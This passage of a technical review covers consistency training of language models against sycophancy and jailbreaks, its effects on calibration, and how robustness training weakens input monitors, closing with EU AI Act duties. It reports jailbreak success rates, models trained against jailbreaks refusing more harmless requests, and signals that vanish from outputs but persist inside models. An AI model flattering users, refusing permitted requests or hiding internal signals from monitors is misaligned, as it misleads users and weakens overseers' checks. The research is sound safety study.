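Here yₜ is the t-th token of the answer (a word or part of a word), and p_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to that token. The method saves labor because nobody has to write correct answers, but the target can be wrong. If the model answers "Jupiter" to the plain question, training teaches it to keep that answer even when the user suggests Saturn.

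Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's internal state instead. It minimizes

average over t and l of ‖ h_θ,t,l(wrapped prompt) − h₀,t,l(clean prompt) ‖²

where h_θ,t,l stands for the activations at token t after layer l, and h₀,t,l for the same activations in the original model. This penalizes every difference that the added text makes to the activations it covers, so one might expect it to erase an internal signal as well as change the answer. It covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching at every position made training go wrong. If a hint comes before the question, the loss covers the whole question. If the hint comes last, the loss covers almost nothing.

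Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the clean prompt into the wrapped one. With this copying, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, resisted wrong suggestions on 86% of questions, up from 49%. A model trained to match the activations without copying reached 64%.

### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Irpan and colleagues measured it by adding wrong suggested answers to prompts with questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They tested four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then a frontier model. BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well, and neither made the models noticeably worse at answering the questions without suggestions.

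The two methods differed more on jailbreaks, which surround a harmful request with text meant to stop the model refusing it. On one test, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. These are the averages over two tests of jailbreaks and two of harmless requests that look harmful:

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
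| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT made the model refuse substantially more of these harmless requests. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the two tests contained only 191 such requests.

The extra refusals suggest that the model had not simply learned to ignore the added text. The researchers kept only training examples in which the model refused the clean request, so the target was always a refusal. A model can meet that target by learning to refuse whenever it detects suspicious text, which would make it more sensitive to the added text. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches the model something like a detector of unsafe prompts that misses many jailbreaks but rarely flags safe ones. Consistency training could therefore strengthen a warning signal if the clean answer is itself a warning, such as a refusal.

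BCT may also leave internal signs of the added text in place. Training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with BCT increased the distance between its activations on clean and wrapped prompts, even though its answers became more alike. Some of this increase could come from the model's general drift away from its original weights. Still, it fits the idea that a signal can fade from the output but remain in the activations.

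Irpan and colleagues warn that their tests were not exhaustive and that models might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test could not reveal this problem, because every suggestion in it was wrong.

### On-policy and layer-specific versions

BCT trains on answers that the original model wrote in advance. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this leads models to memorize the surface form of the training examples. In their version, the model in training answers the wrapped prompt itself, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token of that answer as a reply to the clean prompt. The penalty on token t is

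log p_θ(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | clean prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The penalty is high when the added text makes a token much more likely. Across three models, the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. BCT also lowered one model's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 percentage points, while the on-policy version lowered them by at most about 7.

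The on-policy version also did better than BCT against an attacker trained specifically to defeat each model. Jailbreaks succeeded against the on-policy version about 1% of the time or less. The paper gives the average success rate against BCT as 5% in one place and 13% in another.

Han and colleagues also reversed the usual arrangement to make models more cautious. The frozen copy's prompt included a relevant safety fact, such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes for small children, while the prompt for the model in training contained only a request for a snack recipe. Training therefore rewarded the model for mentioning a danger that was not in its prompt. On safety topics absent from training, the on-policy version did better than ordinary fine-tuning for two of three models and matched it for the third. Whether consistency training suppresses or adds warnings depends on which prompt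 supplies the target.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) matched other parts of the network in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. One method, attention consistency training (AttCT), matches how much each token draws on every other token. Another matches activations inside the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Averaged over five models, AttCT reduced a wrong suggestion's effect on the answer to about 2% of its original size, and the feed-forward method reduced it to 19%.

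Training a model to be stable in one situation could do harm in another. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to respond calmly when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. Its average score for signs of frustration fell from 4.5 to 0.5 out of 10, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should have refused. Transfer could also be beneficial. Training the same model against jailbreaks reduced the influence of wrong suggestions by more than half. These transfer results all come from one model, so they show that such effects are possible but give little evidence of how common they are.

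### Correct cues lose influence too

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether trained models still follow correct suggestions. They define a cue as text that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it, such as "I believe the answer is B". They trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same data with four methods: BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate-matching consistency training (RMCT).

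RMCT uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it, and each answer to the cued question earns the reward

−(p_cued − p_clean) · (a − p_cued)

where p_cued and p_clean are the shares of answers that give the cued letter with and without the cue, and a is 1 if this answer gives it and 0 otherwise. If the cue raises the share from 30% to 70%, an answer that follows it earns −0.12 and one that doesn't earns +0.28. The rewards fall to zero once the two shares match.

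The training set had 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer, or cue, which was correct for 239 questions. Gupta and colleagues then measured two rates. Harmful-cue following is how often a wrong cue makes the model give the cued answer, among questions it answers correctly without a cue. Helpful-cue following is how often a correct cue makes the model answer correctly, among questions it answers wrongly without a cue. They call a method selective if it lowers harmful-cue following by at least 5 points and lowers helpful-cue following by no more than half as much.

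They wrote down their predictions before running each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes held. These are some of the main ones:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Every method at least halves harmful-cue following on Gemma | Failed narrowly, because of AttCT |
| BCT transfers best to new kinds of cue on Gemma | Failed |
| Every method lowers helpful-cue following in every training run | Held on both models |
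| On Llama, every method works much less well after the answer options | Failed, because of RMCT |
| On Llama, the attention heads that carry cues still account for remaining errors | Held |
| Targets that reflect whether the cue is right make BCT selective on Gemma | Failed |

Every method made the trained cue less effective. On Llama, harmful-cue following fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

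| Method | Trained cue | Average of five other kinds of cue |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 20.4 | about 0 |
| ACT | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| AttCT | 28.0 | 7.3 |
| RMCT | 51.3 | 23.3 |

The other kinds of cue included an earlier answer planted in the conversation and worked examples with wrong labels. RMCT also transferred best on Gemma, but there the model had partly learned to prefer the letter D. When there was no cue, it answered D on 54% of questions, and a preference for D makes a model look resistant to cues for A, B and C.

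Correct cues lost at least as much influence as wrong ones. The drop in following correct cues was 1.10 to 1.32 times the drop in following wrong cues on Gemma, and 1.24 to 1.36 times on Llama, except with BCT. BCT's ratio on Llama was 3.55 because it barely reduced how often the model followed wrong cues in this test. A selective method would have had a ratio of 0.5 or less.

These ratios compare cues on different questions. A cue can more easily change a model's answer when the model is unsure, so correct cues may have had more influence to lose. Gupta and colleagues also compared cues on the same questions, all of which the model answered wrongly without a cue. Before the answer options, they suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, each kind of cue swayed the model on more than half of the questions. The drop in influence after training was between 2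 points smaller and 7 points larger for correct cues than for wrong ones. This comparison wasn't among the predictions written in advance, but it is the clearest evidence that the training was unselective.

The training data makes this result less surprising. About 20% of the suggestions were correct, while a random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time. The suggestions contained almost no useful information, so ignoring them all was close to the best policy. The BCT target was also the original model's own answer, which contradicted 144 of the 239 correct suggestions on Gemma and 114 on Llama.

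Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the BCT targets. One variant treats the cue as if it were right with probability r. With K options, the original model's odds for the cued answer are multiplied by

r(K − 1) / (1 − r)

For r = 0.8 and four options, the factor is 12, so an answer the model considered 10% likely becomes about 57% likely. Such targets train the model to follow many cues, right or wrong. This weakened both the resistance to wrong cues and the loss of correct ones. The ratio on Gemma was 1.45, versus 1.26 for ordinary BCT. A variant that used the correct labels still had a ratio of 1.06.

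Rewarding correct answers instead of unchanged ones might work better as the training objective. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues that did this using reinforcement learning, with cues that were right half the time. The models kept their performance when the cue was right.

These results are evidence that the trained models are insensitive to the cue whether it is right or wrong. They don't measure out-of-distribution detection, because "I believe the answer is B" is familiar text and the study recorded answers, not confidence or a detector's score. Ignoring a correct cue isn't a failure on an invariance-based adversarial example either, since the cue doesn't change which answer is right. One could even defend ignoring all cues, as they contain no evidence. The experiments also used two fairly small models that answered with a single letter, whereas BCT and RMCT were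 designed for models that reason before answering.

### The cue's position and its path through the model

The effect of training depended on where the cue appeared in the prompt. When the cue came before the question, as in training, every method reduced how often models followed harmful cues by at least 80% on the main test set. When the cue came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT reduced it by only 14% to 28%. In a separate test with the cue at the very end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT reduced it by less than 10%, and BCT made Llama follow wrong cues more often.

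Cues near the end of the prompt might be stronger, so the researchers compared combinations of wording and position that the original model had followed about equally often. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. RMCT on Llama was much less sensitive to position. BCT also worked on cues at the end of the prompt when the researchers varied the cue's position during training, but this halved its effect on Llama when the cue came first.

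These models were still sensitive to suggestions in general, but most had learned to discount a suggestion in a particular place. This dependence on position counts against the simplest claim that training suppresses the signals. Tests of consistency training should therefore vary the position of the added text.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether training had removed the route by which cues reach the answer. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text, and the same researchers had earlier identified a small group of them that carries cues to the answer. They reset the activations of these heads to their values on the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers, which suggests that training had not removed the route.

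ACT and AttCT seemed to make most of their changes in layers before this group. Copying the trained attention weights from either of two blocks of early layers into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers, while copying the layers after the group reproduced at most 8%. In Gemma, the heads that read the cue attended to it about a fifth less on questions whose answers training had corrected, and hardly any less on questions where the cue still worked.

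The training therefore seems to weaken the cue's influence without removing the pathway it acts through. As with the frozen probes that failed after fine-tuning, a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the information has gone. But these tests examined what causes errors, whereas monitoring depends on whether a probe can detect the cue when the model resists it. Fitting a new probe for the cue's presence before and after each kind of training would test this more directly.

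Some of the apparent resistance to cues may have little to do with training on wrapped prompts. Fine-tuning Gemma on its own answers to clean prompts, without cues, reduced how often it followed the trained cue by two thirds as much as BCT did. The same control made Llama follow cues more. Without this control, researchers could mistake a general effect of fine-tuning for learned invariance.

### When the added text contains evidence

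A model asked how many moons Saturn has may reasonably ignore an unsupported hint, but it should respond if the user pastes in a newer count. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in four open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model answered correctly, they pushed back without evidence and measured how often it abandoned its answer. When it answered incorrectly, they supplied a reference note and measured how often it corrected itself.

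They then trained the models to hold firm under pressure, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. This isn't consistency training in the sense used above, but it also rewards a model for keeping its answer when someone adds text. These are the changes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points:

| Questions | Gives way under pressure | Corrects itself, given a note | Corrects itself, note presented as the user's opinion |
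|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Facts about obscure subjects | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Mathematics problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On the fact-checking questions, the model became less likely to change its answers in general, and its loss of useful corrections outweighed its gain in resistance. On obscure facts, it improved in both respects. Three of the four models showed a trade-off on three of the four question sets. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, rarely yielded before training, and training did not make it more resistant.

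Adding examples in which the model should change its answer repaired much of the damage on Llama-3.1. On the fact-checking questions, this joint training lowered the rate at which the model gave way by 26 points, while corrections rose slightly. On the mathematics problems, however, it raised that rate by 11 points. Results were similarly mixed for image classifiers, where adding example outliers to robust training restored much of the lost detection on some datasets and very little on others.

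Reducing sycophancy without making a model ignore justified corrections may be difficult partly because the same components handle both. Ma and colleagues found that the neurons and attention heads behind sycophantic answers overlapped substantially with those behind justified corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that, across models and simple methods of reducing sycophancy, models that adopted more wrong suggestions also made more use of helpful ones, with a correlation of 0.90 among open models. A low sycophancy score could therefore mean that a model distinguishes good suggestions from bad ones, or only that it rarely changes its answer.

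### Overconfidence after preference training

A language model can also keep its answer while expressing more doubt about it, and tests of whether it follows a cue in the prompt don't measure that doubt. Robustness training may change how much uncertainty a model expresses, but the model's confidence is already unreliable before that training begins. Models tend to be well calibrated before preference training, in which developers train them to favour whichever of two answers people prefer, and overconfident afterwards.

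Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame what they call preference collapse. Let y₁ be the preferred answer to prompt x and y₂ the rejected one. After preference training, it is typical that

p(y₁ | x) / ( p(y₁ | x) + p(y₂ | x) ) > share of people who prefer y₁

If 70% of people prefer the first of two answers, the model might give it a probability of 95%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this overconfidence carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

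Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the finished model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the loss −log p(correct letter | question). As with image classifiers, this loss is highest for confident errors, so training mostly reduces confidence in wrong answers. These are the calibration errors (ECE) on new questions from the same collections and on a separate set of science questions:

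| Model | Same collections, before | Rescaled | Fine-tuned | Science questions, before | Rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 13.3% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 13.2% | 9.9% | 4.2% |

"Rescaled" means temperature rescaling. Fine-tuning removed most of the error on familiar kinds of question without reducing accuracy. Its advantage was less consistent on the science questions, where rescaling did at least as well for two of the four models.

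*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning can restore calibration in a Qwen3 model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model had an ECE of 3.4%, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 88%, compared with 81% after further reinforcement learning.

None of this rewards the models for giving the same output when the prompt changes, so it isn't robustness training. But it means that a study of consistency training can't treat a released model's confidence as a sound baseline. Both experiments also measured the probabilities of fixed answers, and a model that has learned to assign 60% probability to answer B may still write a long reply with no sign of doubt.

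### Uncertainty before and after robustness training

In principle, consistency training need not make a model more confident. Suppose the original model answers the plain question about moons with "Saturn" 60% of the time and "Jupiter" 40%. If developers sample the BCT targets from these answers, the average loss for giving "Saturn" a probability q on the wrapped prompt is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

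The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, so training copies the model's uncertainty along with its answer. If the developers always use the most likely answer instead, the loss becomes −log q and training pushes q towards 1. The on-policy loss is also lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Under the first and on-policy losses, a model that is overconfident on the clean prompt should stay overconfident on the wrapped one.

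The risk is greater when the added text should change the model's confidence. For example, the user might mention that astronomers have just revised the counts, or leave it unclear whether the question includes unconfirmed moons. The model should then sound less certain or ask what the user means. A model that has learned to be as confident as it would be on the clean prompt might do neither. The results on cues make this plausible but don't establish it, because researchers scored only which answer the model gave.

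Direct measurements are scarce. Irpan and colleagues noticed that Gemini's refusals were less varied after BCT than after ACT, and suggested that BCT may make a model's responses more predictable. Their comparison was informal and covered responses to jailbreaks, and less varied wording doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less uncertain about facts.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, do report calibration before and after adversarial training. They applied PGD-style perturbations to the model's word embeddings. The AUROC here measures how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones:

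| Task | ECE, ordinary | ECE, adversarial | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 14.2% | 15.7% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 10.9% | 12.8% | 64.4% | 65.1% |
| Classifying topics | 8.8% | 10.3% | 65.9% | 66.8% |

Calibration got slightly worse on all three tasks, but the ranking of answers by uncertainty got slightly better. Adding a consistency loss over paraphrases and small edits instead reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on question answering from 14.2% to 7.9%. A further term that raised uncertainty wherever predictions were unstable reduced it to 5.8%.

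These figures are weak evidence because the paper doesn't identify the model or the datasets, gives no error bars, and reverses an inequality in deriving its main theorem. They still suggest that adversarial training and consistency training could affect a language model's calibration in opposite directions, so researchers should test them separately.

Training a model to be more sycophantic hasn't had a clear effect on calibration either. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that expected calibration error rose by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. So there is little reason to assume that reducing sycophancy alone would improve calibration.

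No study from 2026 seems to have measured how often a language model declines to answer an uncertain question, or asks for clarification, before and after consistency training. The closest measurements are of how often models refuse requests that look harmful, but those refusals reflect a judgement about safety more than doubt about an answer. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) trains the same model on the same data with three objectives and compares the resulting confidence. This design is useful, but none of the three is a consistency objective.

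A test for this gap could ask each question in four forms: alone, with an unsupported hint, with real evidence, and with a change that makes the question ambiguous. Researchers would compare the original model, a consistency-trained one, and a control fine-tuned on its own answers to clean prompts, recording each model's answer, its confidence, and how often it declined to answer or asked what the user meant. Selective training would reduce the effect of the hint but leave the responses to evidence and ambiguity intact. If the original and control models became less confident when the question was ambiguous but the consistency-trained model did not, that would be direct evidence that the training suppresses expressed uncertainty.

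## What this means for monitoring deployed systems

Suppose a classifier receives a million inputs a day, 1,000 of them unfamiliar, and its monitor's threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. When Song and colleagues tested the ODIN detector on CIFAR-10 networks, 24.7% of unfamiliar ImageNet pictures passed with ordinary training and 72.8% with adversarial training. At those rates, a day's results would be:

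| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs missed | 247 | 728 |
| Unfamiliar inputs caught | 753 | 272 |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 49,950 |
| All alarms | 50,703 | 50,222 |

The monitor misses almost three times as many unfamiliar inputs after adversarial training, but the total number of alarms falls by less than 1%. A dashboard that counts alarms would hardly show the loss, because the choice of threshold fixes the number of false alarms in advance. Clear weather that lowered the false-alarm rate from 5% to 4.95% would change the total about as much.

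Engineers could detect the problem with two inexpensive measurements. First, they could review 1,000 randomly chosen alarms, which would include about 15 unfamiliar inputs before the change and 5 after it. Second, they could run 200 known unfamiliar inputs through a copy of the system each day. About 49 would raise no alarm before the change and 146 after it, a difference far too large to be chance, but this test covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input that the engineers thought to include.

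### Where a monitor can get its signal

A monitor can use the model's outputs, its features, a separate model, or statistics over a stream of inputs. They differ in which kinds of training can disturb them and in what they cost:

| Source of the signal | Training that can disturb it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | Anything that changes the model's confidence, such as adversarial training, CutMix or preference training | Almost no extra computation, but often the largest loss after adversarial training |
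| The model's features | Any update that moves or shrinks the differences the detector relies on | Access to the model's internals, and refitting after updates |
| A separate model | Only changes to the separate model or to its reference data | A second model to run on every input, with no information about what the main model can handle |
| A stream of inputs or outputs | None for inputs; for outputs, any training that makes them steadier | Delay, and little chance of catching a single unfamiliar input |

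The detectors that Krumpl and colleagues recommend for networks trained in unusual ways need access to the network's features. A carmaker that buys its vision system from a supplier may receive only its outputs, which is one reason to consider a separate monitor.

### Separate models

Robustness training can't weaken a detector that never uses the main model, though such a detector may be weak to begin with. The detector's score depends only on the input and its own weights, which stay the same when developers retrain the main model.

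Song and colleagues tested two detectors that are separate from the classifier. One was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images, and it flagged images that it rebuilt badly. The other, Deep-SVDD, draws a sphere around the features of familiar images and flags anything outside it. The autoencoder missed 53.5% of ImageNet pictures and Deep-SVDD missed 58.6%, and both missed more than 90% of photographs from the internet. ODIN did much better on both sets when used with an ordinary classifier. With an adversarially trained classifier, ODIN did worse than both detectors on ImageNet pictures but still better on internet photographs.

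An engineer could run two monitors and raise an alarm if either one flags the input. If ODIN on the robust network missed 72.8% of unfamiliar inputs, the autoencoder missed 53.5%, and their misses were independent, the pair would miss 39%. But the false-alarm rate would nearly double, from 5% to 9.75%, or about 97,000 false alarms a day in the example above. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the two detectors are likely to miss some of the same inputs.

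Better features can make a separate monitor much stronger. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used large vision models that other developers had trained on broad collections of images. They ran street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset through each model and estimated how densely the resulting features filled each region of feature space. The monitor flags a new image as unfamiliar if its features fall in a sparse region.

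Their best results came from a normalizing flow, an invertible network g that turns the features f of familiar images into a standard normal distribution. The score is

log p(f) = log N(g(f); 0, I) + log |det ∂g/∂f|

The first term is high when g(f) lies near the centre of the normal distribution. The second corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f.

Keser and colleagues compared these monitors with detectors attached to a driving network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The table gives each monitor's FPR95:

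| Monitor | Real obstacles on the road | Objects inserted by software | Dense artificial fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving network, energy | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Driving network, nearest neighbour | 78% | 91% | 88% |
| Driving network, GradNorm | 43% | 94% | 6% |
| Separate ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, flow | 63% | 74% | 25% |
| Separate Swin-B trained on ImageNet, flow | 44% | 53% | 35% |
| Separate Swin-B from Grounding DINO, flow | 16% | 2% | 0% |

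Grounding DINO is a model that finds objects in images from text descriptions. The monitor was by far the best of the six when it used Grounding DINO's features, but with features from a separate ResNet-50 it missed more real obstacles than GradNorm did inside the driving network. When the researchers replaced the flow that estimates density with average similarity to the training images, the Grounding DINO monitor missed 47% of real obstacles and 83% of inserted objects.

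Even the best monitor missed 35% of images taken in real rain and 36% of those with light artificial fog, though it missed only 4% of those taken in real snow. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the detectors inside the driving network. Several had an AUROC close to 50%, possibly because methods designed to classify whole images don't suit a network that labels pixels. The benchmark didn't compare ordinary and robust versions of the driving network, so it provides evidence about where to put a monitor but not about the effect of robustness training.

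A separate monitor also can't determine whether the main model will cope with an unfamiliar input. Keser and colleagues ran driving networks trained on Cityscapes on street scenes from India. At a threshold that passed 95% of Cityscapes images, the best monitor flagged essentially every Indian image, although one of the networks still had a mean accuracy of 63% on them. When the researchers kept only the quarter of Indian images that looked most familiar to the monitor, that network's average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 44% to 49%. The monitor's score is therefore somewhat related to the risk of errors, but a car can't discard three quarters of its camera images for such a small improvement.

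Robustness training could make these unnecessary alarms more common. If the road-sign classifier learns to read signs through snow, a separate monitor will keep flagging snowy scenes as often as before, even though the classifier now gets more of them right. The engineer could refit the monitor on the classifier's new training images, including the snowy ones, so that it accepts snow. With a separate monitor, someone has to decide which changes are harmless, whereas adversarial training may change the alarm without anyone deciding that it should.

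### Statistics over a stream

Some problems develop over many inputs. A camera lens might slowly get dirty, or a car might move to a country with different signs. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, test for such changes by training a small network to guess which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, no network can do better than chance. The test keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and after n guesses, Sₙ of them right, is

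Mₙ = exp(Sₙ) / ( (1 + e)/2 )ⁿ

A right guess multiplies the score by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54. The average of these two factors is 1, so the score doesn't rise on average while the network is guessing at random. The score is then a martingale, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The monitor raises an alarm at 100, which takes at least 13 guesses. The 1% limit covers the whole run, so engineers can check the score as often as they like without adding false alarms. *WATCH* (2025) develops a related family of tests for deployed AI systems that also allow checking at any time.

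Hindy and colleagues tried the method on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. One monitor used the camera images. Another used the system's outputs, which are estimates of the aircraft's distance from the centreline and of its heading error. These are the average numbers of steps before an alarm, over 100 trials:

| Change | Hindy and colleagues' method | Older martingale method |
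|---|---|---|
| Camera images get noisier | 14.9 | 38.1 |
| Aircraft moves to a new airport | 21.7 | 62.8 |

Neither method raised a false alarm in these trials. Which monitor responds first also helps identify the cause. Noise in the camera changes the images before it changes the outputs much, while a new airport changes both. The right repair depends on the cause. After the move to a new airport, average squared error rose from 0.17 to 0.77. Retraining with extra weight on recent images reduced it to 0.23, but replacing the camera left it at 0.76.

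Robustness training could help or harm this kind of diagnosis, though Hindy and colleagues didn't test either effect. A network trained to ignore camera noise would keep its outputs steady when the camera degraded, which would make a camera fault easier to identify. But if the network also became insensitive to real differences between airports, its outputs might hardly change at a new airport. Only the image monitor would respond, so the engineer might mistake the new airport for a camera fault and replace a working camera.

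Stream tests are also poorly suited to rare inputs. With the formula above, the score tends to grow only if more than about 62% of guesses are right. If 0.1% of inputs suddenly came from an unfamiliar class, as in the example with a million inputs, even a perfect guesser would be right only 50.05% of the time, so the test would almost never raise an alarm. Hindy and colleagues likewise distinguish a single dangerous input, which needs an immediate response, from a shift in the distribution, which calls for retraining or repair over a longer period.

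A monitor can also combine changes in the stream with the model's response to them. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, proposes the score

h = s² · G

where s is the speed at which the average input is moving and G is the model's average squared sensitivity to movement in the directions of the drift. Landers also proposes training that penalizes sensitivity in the directions in which developers expect inputs to drift. If that training halves the sensitivity, G and h fall to a quarter of their previous values, even if the inputs are drifting just as fast.

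That is partly the intention, because drift that doesn't affect the model's output may be harmless. But Landers's analysis also allows errors to increase in another way. At each moment, the rate at which the expected loss changes is at most

β · (rate of change in the model's output) + q

where β is a constant and q covers changes in the right answer as the inputs drift. The training reduces only the first term. Suppose a country gradually redesigns its signs, and a classifier trained in this way keeps giving the old answers. Its errors would increase while h stayed low. A monitor that tracked only s would still respond. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result, but it describes the central worry about robustness training quite precisely.

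### Checks after a training change

The evidence supports several checks whenever developers retrain a monitored model. Researchers have tested parts of each one, but mostly not on deployed systems:

| Check | What researchers have tested | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Measure detection again after every training change | Detection varied with the training method across dozens of image classifiers | Routine updates to deployed models can have effects of similar size |
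| Refit thresholds and probes | New probes recovered nearly all of the lost performance after ordinary fine-tuning of language models | Refitting works as well after robustness training |
| Test changes that alter the right answer as well as changes that don't | Robust digit classifiers missed altered digits, and consistency-trained language models made less use of correct cues | Models that pass these tests are also better at flagging unfamiliar inputs |
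| Report detection beside robustness | Several studies found that one improved while the other got worse | Publishing both numbers leads developers to choose safer models |

Refitting the threshold restores the intended false-alarm rate, but the detector can still miss more unfamiliar inputs than it did before robustness training. In the earlier invented example of an ordinary and a robust road-sign classifier, the ordinary version's threshold of about 0.65 would flag 64% of familiar signs if applied to the robust version. Lowering it to 0.35 brings false alarms back to 5%, but the robust version still misses about twice as many unfamiliar signs as the ordinary one. Engineers should therefore record the share of unfamiliar inputs missed at the new threshold before they deploy the model.

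The test set should also be varied. When Song and colleagues blurred unfamiliar pictures or changed their geometry, the Mahalanobis detector missed about five times as many from two collections but slightly fewer from two others. When they switched the familiar data from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet, the share of noise images that ODIN failed to flag rose from less than 15% to 100%. They recommend testing detectors with different network designs and different familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and on corrupted and deliberately attacked inputs.

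For the road-sign classifier, a test that preserves the label might add snow to a stop sign, and the answer should stay the same. A test that changes the label might repaint a "30" as an "80", which should change the answer, or replace the number with an unknown symbol, which should trigger the monitor's alarm. The engineers should record the detector's score as well as the answer. For a language model, the equivalent tests add correct cues and real evidence to the prompt as well as misleading hints.

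*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) suggests two tests that don't require outside data. In one, developers hold out part of the training data and check the trained model for feature collapse on it. In the other, they hold out certain combinations of familiar conditions. A car's developers might train on triangular signs and on night scenes but never on triangular signs at night. Valentin leaves open whether such an input should count as unfamiliar if the model handles it well, so developers have to decide this before they can score the test.

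### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act covers robustness and monitoring in separate articles. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment, which backup or fail-safe plans can help achieve. Where appropriate, they must also include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

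Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't require them to declare how many unfamiliar inputs the system fails to flag. A provider could adopt adversarial training to meet the duty on adversarial examples and report the new accuracy, but not disclose any drop in the system's ability to flag unfamiliar inputs. A regulator might still argue that such a drop violates the general duty of resilience. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness.

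*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it continues to meet the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. It does not require an alarm on each unfamiliar input, but it gives providers a reason to sample unflagged inputs, because a provider that kept only the flagged ones would have no record of the 728 misses in the example above.

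Article 15 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of the regulated products covered by Annex I.

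The date for Article 72 is less clear, because the article lies outside the postponed part of the Act, and the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, treats the article as applicable from that date to some products under Annex I. In slides that the Council circulated as *Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2025), the Commission argued instead that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so duties elsewhere in the Act may formally apply but have no practical effect. The slides discussed the proposal, but the final regulation postpones the same classification rules. The Commission's reading therefore seems stronger, and Article 72 should take practical effect on the same dates as Article 15.

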